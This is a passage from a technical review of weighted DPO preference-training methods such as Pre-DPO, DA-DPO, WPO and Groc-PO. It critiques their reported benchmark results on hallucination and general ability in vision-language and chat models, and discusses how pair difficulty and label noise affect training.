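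| WPO | Product of the two responses' likelihood scores | Outside the logarithm | Pairs the current model would write |
| HalluVL-DPO | Judge's score (1 to 3) over the task's average | Outside the logarithm | Pairs with a clear contrast |

DA-DPO builds on *β-DPO* (2024). In β-DPO, *M* is the average reward gap in a batch, *M₀* is a running average of these gaps, and *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. In Groc-PO, *s* is the stage of the task (1, 2 or 3).

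### The weights that plain DPO already sets

The gradient of plain DPO already weights each pair by σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. Pan and colleagues point out that the reference model helps to set this weight, because a reference that strongly favours the chosen response lowers Δ and so raises the weight.

Pre-DPO uses an already trained model as the reference, so the weights differ between pairs from the first step. Suppose β is 0.05 and the first training run reached a preference gap of 40 on one pair but −20 on another. The second run then starts with a weight of 0.88 for the first pair and 0.27 for the second. Pan and colleagues describe the favoured pairs as easier to learn, which would mean that Pre-DPO, like Selective DPO, emphasises easier pairs.

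On Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Pre-DPO raised AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 points over the DPO or SimPO run that supplied its reference model. More training does not explain the gain. A second pass of plain DPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's win rate from 36.3% to 35.2%, whereas Pre-DPO reached 39.3% with the same training compute.

It is less certain that the gain comes from recognising which pairs are easy. Pan and colleagues split a dataset in half and compared references trained on the same half as the new model with references trained on the other half. On one half, plain DPO scored 11.6, Pre-DPO with the other half's reference scored 12.9, and Pre-DPO with its own half's reference scored 13.9. On the other half, the scores were 13.9, 13.8 and 14.1, in the same order. The reference therefore seems to help mainly on pairs it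 was trained on, and on the second half it hardly helped. Pan and colleagues measured only chat quality, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

### How DA-DPO estimates difficulty

DA-DPO takes its weights from models that are not being trained for the purpose. One is CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. The other is LLaVA-1.5, which supplies the log-probability of each response given the image and question. For each pair, Qiu and colleagues do the following:

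1. They subtract the rejected response's CLIP score from the chosen one's, and do the same with LLaVA's log-probabilities.
2. They convert each difference to a number between 0 and 1 that shows where the pair falls in the whole dataset, assuming a normal distribution.
3. They average the two numbers, giving more weight to whichever model ranks the dataset's pairs more accurately. In the main experiment, CLIP counts for 53% and LLaVA for 47%.
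4. They add 1 and multiply β by the result.

With a base β of 0.2, the hardest pairs have a β near 0.2 and the easiest have one near 0.4. Because of the crossover described earlier, the easiest pairs get up to twice the gradient weight of the hardest until their preference gap reaches about 4.4, and less after that. DA-DPO is therefore better described as stopping early on easy pairs than as favouring hard pairs from the start.

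The pairs treated as "hard" also include those for which CLIP and LLaVA score the rejected response higher, not just close comparisons. The differences keep their sign, so these pairs get the lowest scores. On the main training dataset, a CLIP model ranked 77% of pairs correctly and LLaVA ranked 64% correctly, so such reversals are common. A pair can therefore count as hard because the error is subtle, the estimator is wrong or the label is wrong.

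Qiu and colleagues argue that DA-DPO is needed because plain DPO overfits to easy pairs. They divided held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty and tracked the implicit reward during training, with three random seeds. Plain DPO raised the reward fastest on the easiest group, and DA-DPO narrowed the difference between the easiest and hardest groups. But overfitting usually means doing better on training data than on held-out data, and this experiment only compares groups of held-out pairs. A larger β on easy pairs should also narrow the difference whether or not it improves the model.

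### What DA-DPO recovered

The main experiment used BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs about images. The rejected responses came from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Lower is better in the first two rows.

| Benchmark | Before | Plain DPO | DA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMBER hallucination | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
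| Object HalBench, response level | 54.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| AMBER coverage | 51.0 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| POPE F1 | 85.8 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| MME perception | 1,510.7 | 1,409.4 | 1,406.6 |

Plain DPO on images caused larger losses of general ability here than in any comparison so far, and DA-DPO reversed most of them. It recovered 14.5 of the 16.7 points lost on GQA and 7.0 of the 8.3 lost on SEED-Bench, but the MME perception score fell by about 100 points with either loss. Coverage rose well above its starting level, so the drop in hallucination did not come from saying less.

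However, the comparison is flawed because the two models were trained with different values of β. The plain DPO model, a checkpoint that BPO's creators released, used β = 0.1. DA-DPO's β averages about 0.3, because its base β is 0.2 and its multiplier averages about 1.5. Qiu and colleagues also trained models with both losses at other values of β. The next table orders those runs by average β, taking 1.5 as DA-DPO's average multiplier.

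| Training | Average β | GQA | SEED-Bench | AMBER hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0.10 | 45.3 | 57.7 | 35.7 |
| DA-DPO | 0.15 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 32.5 |
| Plain DPO | 0.20 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 30.0 |
| Plain DPO | 0.30 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 29.4 |
| DA-DPO | 0.30 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 28.0 |
| Plain DPO | 0.40 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 |
| DA-DPO | 0.45 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 25.8 |
| DA-DPO | 0.60 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 28.4 |

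Plain DPO collapses on GQA only in the released checkpoint. Every other plain DPO run scored between 56.8 and 58.9, so most of the 14.5-point recovery is possible without difficulty weights. Most of the improvement on AMBER also disappears at an average β of 0.3, where DA-DPO's advantage is 1.4 points, or about 14 of 1,004 descriptions.

On SEED-Bench, however, all four DA-DPO runs scored higher than all four plain DPO runs, and the difference at the matched β is 10 points. This is good evidence that varying β between pairs helped in a way that changing β for all of them did not.

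The scores also vary in ways that β does not explain. Plain DPO's SEED-Bench score drops from 57.7 to 47.9 and then rises to 54.7. The benchmark has about 14,000 questions, so a small test set can't explain these swings. They might reflect how the model formats its answers, since GQA and SEED-Bench require a word or a letter and preference training can teach a model to write more. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but Qiu and colleagues report only one run for each setting.

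Results on other models were mixed. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the SEED-Bench score fell from 67.5 to 53.5 with plain DPO and to 61.4 with DA-DPO. For the newer LLaVA-OneVision, it fell from 75.8 to 73.7 with plain DPO and to 75.6 with DA-DPO. Qiu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 50,000 pairs and conclude that DA-DPO preserved its general performance. Its SEED-Bench score held steady, but GQA fell from 62.5 to 56.4, POPE from 88.6 to 80.6 and AMBER coverage from 68.0 to 57.6.

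### Whether easy pairs do the damage

If easy pairs cause the loss of ability, removing them should prevent it. Qiu and colleagues trained plain DPO after dropping the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of BPO:

| Pairs dropped | GQA | SEED-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Easiest 10% | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Easiest 25% | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 50% | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| None, with DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 |

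Filtering out easy pairs raised the GQA score and lowered the SEED-Bench score. Qiu and colleagues don't state which β they used for the filtered runs. If it was 0.2, as in their general settings, the right baseline is 58.5 on GQA and 47.9 on SEED-Bench, and filtering lowered the GQA score and raised the SEED-Bench score. Filtering doesn't restore both scores in either case.

Their explanation is that filtering also discards useful variety. That is hard to reconcile with their own results on two much smaller datasets. The same LLaVA model scored 59.8 on GQA and 63.5 on SEED-Bench after plain DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, and 60.7 and 64.5 with 10,000 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. Both results are far better than those from the 90,000 pairs that remained after the strictest filter.

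The trouble may lie in how BPO's pairs were made. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) trained the same LLaVA model with plain DPO on about 70,000 pairs of its own descriptions. The model's score on SEED-Bench's image questions fell only from 66.8 to 66.2, and its MME perception score rose from 1,474 to 1,519. BPO's rejected responses contain artificial errors that the model might rarely make, and learning to avoid them could change the model in ways that have little to do with difficulty.

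Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty more directly by training with plain DPO on each quarter of BPO separately. Each cell shows the hallucination rate on AMBER, then the response-level rate on Object HalBench.

| Quarter | Ranked by CLIP | Ranked by LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest | 37.6 / 41.3 | 35.4 / 46.7 |
| Second hardest | 37.5 / 43.0 | 32.3 / 42.3 |
| Second easiest | 37.9 / 51.0 | 30.5 / 48.3 |
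| Easiest | 38.9 / 52.7 | 32.4 / 46.3 |

They conclude that the second-hardest quarter is the most useful and that training reduces hallucination less as pairs get easier. They attribute the hardest quarter's weaker results to noise, such as "rejected" answers that are actually correct. The table only partly supports their conclusion. When CLIP ranks the pairs, harder quarters do clearly better on Object HalBench but barely differ on AMBER. When LLaVA ranks them, the hardest quarter does worst on AMBER and the second-easiest does best. None of these models were tested on GQA or SEED-Bench, so the results don't show which pairs weaken a model's general abilities.

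The choice of estimator also affects the full method. Qiu and colleagues replaced each of the two scoring models with a newer or larger one:

| CLIP model | Language model | AMBER hallucination | SEED-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L | LLaVA-1.5 | 28.0 | 64.8 |
| EVA-CLIP 8B | LLaVA-1.5 | 31.8 | 56.2 |
| ViT-L | LLaVA-OneVision | 31.4 | 65.2 |
| EVA-CLIP 8B | LLaVA-OneVision | 25.5 | 65.5 |

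They describe performance as similar across these choices and call the framework robust to them. But using the larger CLIP model with LLaVA-1.5 lowered the SEED-Bench score by 8.6 points, putting it below the released DPO checkpoint's. The same CLIP model gave the best result in the table when paired with LLaVA-OneVision. Either the difficulty scores matter a great deal or runs with the same method vary widely, and either would weaken the claim of robustness.

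Scoring the 180,000 pairs took about 41 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 282 to train and run a reward model for the same purpose.

### Asking a judge which pairs are informative

Khayatan and colleagues want models to stop accepting false premises in questions about images. If someone asks which logo is on the batter's cap and the batter has no cap, the model should say there is no cap. Their benchmark, HalluScope, includes such questions, along with yes/no questions about present objects, random absent objects and plausible absent ones. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 rejected the false premise only 5.9% of the time.

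Khayatan and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 pairs, and GPT-5 mini scored the contrast within each pair. A pair scores 1 if its responses mean nearly the same thing, 2 if they mention the same objects but differ in details, and 3 if one mentions an object missing from the other. The researchers then divided each score by the average for its type of task. Pairs that teach the model to reject false premises concern whole objects, so they would otherwise outweigh pairs about colours and other attributes.

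The score measures how different the two texts are, which is not quite the same as how much the model can learn from them. The weights also have little room to vary. Only about 1,500 of the 20,000 pairs got a score of 1, so more than nine in ten pairs have a weight proportional to 2 or 3 within each task.

The weighted and unweighted LLaVA-1.5 runs used the same training settings. All rows except the MME and MM-Vet scores are percentages, and lower is better only for CHAIR.

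| Test | Before | Plain DPO | With judge's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects a false premise | 5.9 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| Confirms a present object | 94.9 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Denies a plausible absent object | 58.5 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| CHAIR, response level | 53.0 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| MME perception | 1,493 | 1,360 | 1,315 |
| ScienceQA | 65.5 | 62.7 | 63.0 |
| MM-Vet | 38.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 |

The preference pairs themselves account for nearly all of the improvement on false premises. The weights mostly made the model more likely to answer "no". They raised accuracy on plausible absent objects by 4.8 points and lowered it on present objects by 3.1, so the average of the two rose by less than a point. Image descriptions became slightly less accurate.

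The weights had no clear effect on general abilities. Compared with plain DPO, they lowered MME perception scores on all three models that Khayatan and colleagues trained, by 45 points on LLaVA-1.5, 6 on Qwen2-VL and 13 on Qwen2.5-VL. They raised MM-Vet scores on all three by about a point, but that test has only 218 questions. The choice of model mattered more than the weights. Both Qwen models stayed close to their starting scores with either loss, while LLaVA-1.5 got worse on all four general tests.

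The weights look better on Qwen2-VL, where the response-level CHAIR rate fell from 23.4 to 19.4 and the rejection of false premises rose from 80.4% to 82.8%. However, these gains could easily come from the training settings, which Khayatan and colleagues chose separately for each version. The unweighted run used batches of 64 pairs and the weighted run used batches of 16, so the weighted model took four times as many steps on the same data. The runs also differed in how many parameters they trained.

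Khayatan and colleagues also varied the data instead of the weights, training LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 pairs with a score of 2, 9,000 with a score of 3, or an equal mix of the two.

| Training pairs | Rejects a false premise | Confirms a present object | Denies a plausible absent object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score 2 | 64.0 | 88.4 | 74.8 |
| Score 3 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| Equal mix | 79.5 | 80.8 | 84.7 |

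Training on pairs with a clear contrast made the model better at rejecting false premises, but it then failed to confirm a quarter of the objects that were present. Averaged over the last two columns, the score-2 and score-3 models score almost the same, at 81.6 and 81.8. Khayatan and colleagues explain that more of the score-3 pairs have a chosen answer that denies an object. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on more denials, and is only weak evidence on whether contrast makes a pair informative.

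### Favouring what the model would write

WPO's weight has nothing to do with how far apart the two responses are. Its purpose is to make training on other models' text resemble training on the model's own. Besides averaging over tokens, Zhou and colleagues' default version adjusts for how uncertain the model is:

w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) Σ log [ π(y_t|x, y_<t) / Σ_v π(v|x, y_<t)² ] )

The sum in the denominator runs over the vocabulary and gives the expected probability of a token sampled from the model. If five words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2 and the sum is also 0.2, so any of them contributes a ratio of 1. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the unlikely word contributes only 0.12. The weight therefore falls when a word is much less likely than the alternatives, but not when many words are about equally likely. On Mistral 7B,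 this adjustment raised WPO's length-controlled win rate from 22.0 to 24.4, compared with 20.6 for plain DPO.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their main comparisons five times, which makes these results more reliable than most in this area. With pairs written by other models, WPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on Mistral and 5.6 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the data also included the model's own responses, WPO's advantages were 4.1 and 1.6 points. Llama's smaller gain fits the rationale for WPO, since there is less to correct when some responses already come from the model, but Mistral's slightly larger gain does not.

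Most of the benefit comes from the rejected response's likelihood. Weighting pairs by that alone did about as well as the full method, but weighting them by the chosen response's likelihood alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This makes sense if rejected responses mainly help by correcting mistakes the model would actually make, since lowering the probability of text it would never write achieves little. The same reasoning would help explain the poor results with BPO's artificial errors.

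WPO did not preserve other abilities better than DPO. Its average over six knowledge and reasoning tests was lower in all four settings, by 0.2 and 0.3 points on Mistral and by 1.4 points in both Llama settings. Its worst result was on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where Llama scored 66.7 after WPO on the mixed data, compared with 75.1 after DPO on the same data and 75.8 before training. In longer training, however, DPO's chat scores fell sharply after two passes through the data, while WPO's stayed steady for five.

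A test on speech found no such protection. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained the speech model CosyVoice to prefer real recordings to its own output. WPO is meant to handle this kind of mismatch, where the chosen responses come from outside the model. The rate of wrongly spoken words rose from 3.9% to 4.6% with DPO and 4.8% with WPO. When they reduced β from 0.1 to 0.01, the rate reached 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO. Two losses that treat the chosen and rejected responses separately kept it below 3.8% at both values of β. Vu and colleagues report only one result per setting, so the small difference between DPO and WPO means little. But WPO clearly did not solve the problem.

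### The dispute over hard and easy pairs

Groc-PO and FocalPO are the most directly opposed, because both base a pair's weight on σ(βΔ), the probability that the current model's implicit rewards assign to the correct ranking, but Groc-PO lowers the weight as this probability rises and FocalPO raises it. The table compares the resulting step factors, divided by β, with each weight treated as constant within a step. Groc-PO's exponent η is set to 2, as in its main experiments. To represent FocalPO, the table uses σ(βΔ) itself as the weight, which shows the direction of FocalPO's weighting but not its exact strength.

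| σ(βΔ) | Plain DPO | Groc-PO's hardness weight | Opposite weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (badly misranked) | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (well separated) | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

In plain DPO, a badly misranked pair has nine times the influence of a well-separated one. Groc-PO raises the ratio to 729. The opposite weight gives the two pairs equal influence and gives the most influence to pairs whose responses the model scores about equally. Zheng and colleagues describe hard pairs as those whose responses the model scores as similar in quality, but their formula gives more weight to pairs the model misranks than to pairs with similar scores.

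They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 17,199 pairs covering three stages for each image: listing the objects, describing the scene and answering a question that requires reasoning. A second weight favours the later stages, with values of 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Their ablation reports the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench:

| Loss | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 60.0 |
| Stage weight only | 55.0 |
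| Hardness weight only | 57.0 |
| Both | 47.0 |
| Both, with stage weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 | 55.5 |

The hardness weight alone improves about three of the benchmark's 96 answers. Together the two weights improve about 12, more than the sum of their separate effects, but most of that gain disappears with slightly steeper stage weights. A result that depends so much on one setting could be due to chance, especially with so few questions.

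The full method did not harm general abilities. Zheng and colleagues report that it scored 67.1 on SEED-Bench, compared with 66.4 for plain DPO, and 72.9 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 69.1. But their data adds two new stages to the existing human corrections, and the ablation does not cover these benchmarks, so the higher scores may be unrelated to the weights.

Part of the wider dispute comes from differing definitions of a hard pair. DA-DPO calls a pair hard if outside models rank its responses wrongly or cannot tell them apart. Selective DPO calls it hard if a model trained on other pairs still has a high loss on it. Pre-DPO looks at what a model achieved after training on the pair. A subtle error in an image might be hard for CLIP but easy to learn, in which case DA-DPO and Pre-DPO would both favour the pair without contradicting each other. A pair can also count as "informative" in one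 paper and easy in another. Khayatan and colleagues' judge gives its highest score to a pair in which one response denies there is a bus and the other describes its colour, while DA-DPO may treat that pair as easy and stop training on it early. Groc-PO and FocalPO use the same quantity, however, so differing definitions cannot explain their disagreement.

Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that larger models have the capacity to learn from harder pairs. The image experiments support this only weakly. DA-DPO's advantage over plain DPO was greater for the larger LLaVA-1.5 model than for the smaller one, at 7.9 versus 7.0 points on SEED-Bench and 13.5 versus 7.7 on AMBER. But the comparison for the smaller model depends heavily on β, and Qiu and colleagues did not train the larger model on separate difficulty groups.

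Label noise accounts for more of the pattern. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, regardless of their labels. Of the pairs that appear misranked, 31% then have a wrong label, compared with under 3% of the rest. A loss that concentrates on misranked pairs therefore also concentrates on wrong labels. This would explain why the hardest quarter of BPO was not reliably the best, and why methods that favour easy pairs do well on UltraFeedback, where an AI model assigned the scores.

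Compagnoni and colleagues trained on extremely noisy labels. They labelled pairs by counting hallucinated objects with an automatic detector, and in nearly 90% of the pairs the two responses tied, so the labels were arbitrary. Plain DPO on all the pairs still cut the hallucination rate on AMBER from 35.0% to 17.2%. Dropping the ties lowered it further, to 14.7%, though coverage also fell from 48.4% to 46.6%. Arbitrary labels on tied pairs mostly waste training, because their effects roughly cancel out. Consistently wrong labels should do more harm, and a loss like Groc-PO's would give them the most weight. Zheng and colleagues had people check about 12% of their chosen responses and took another third of their pairs from human corrections, which may be why giving misranked pairs more weight did not hurt their results.
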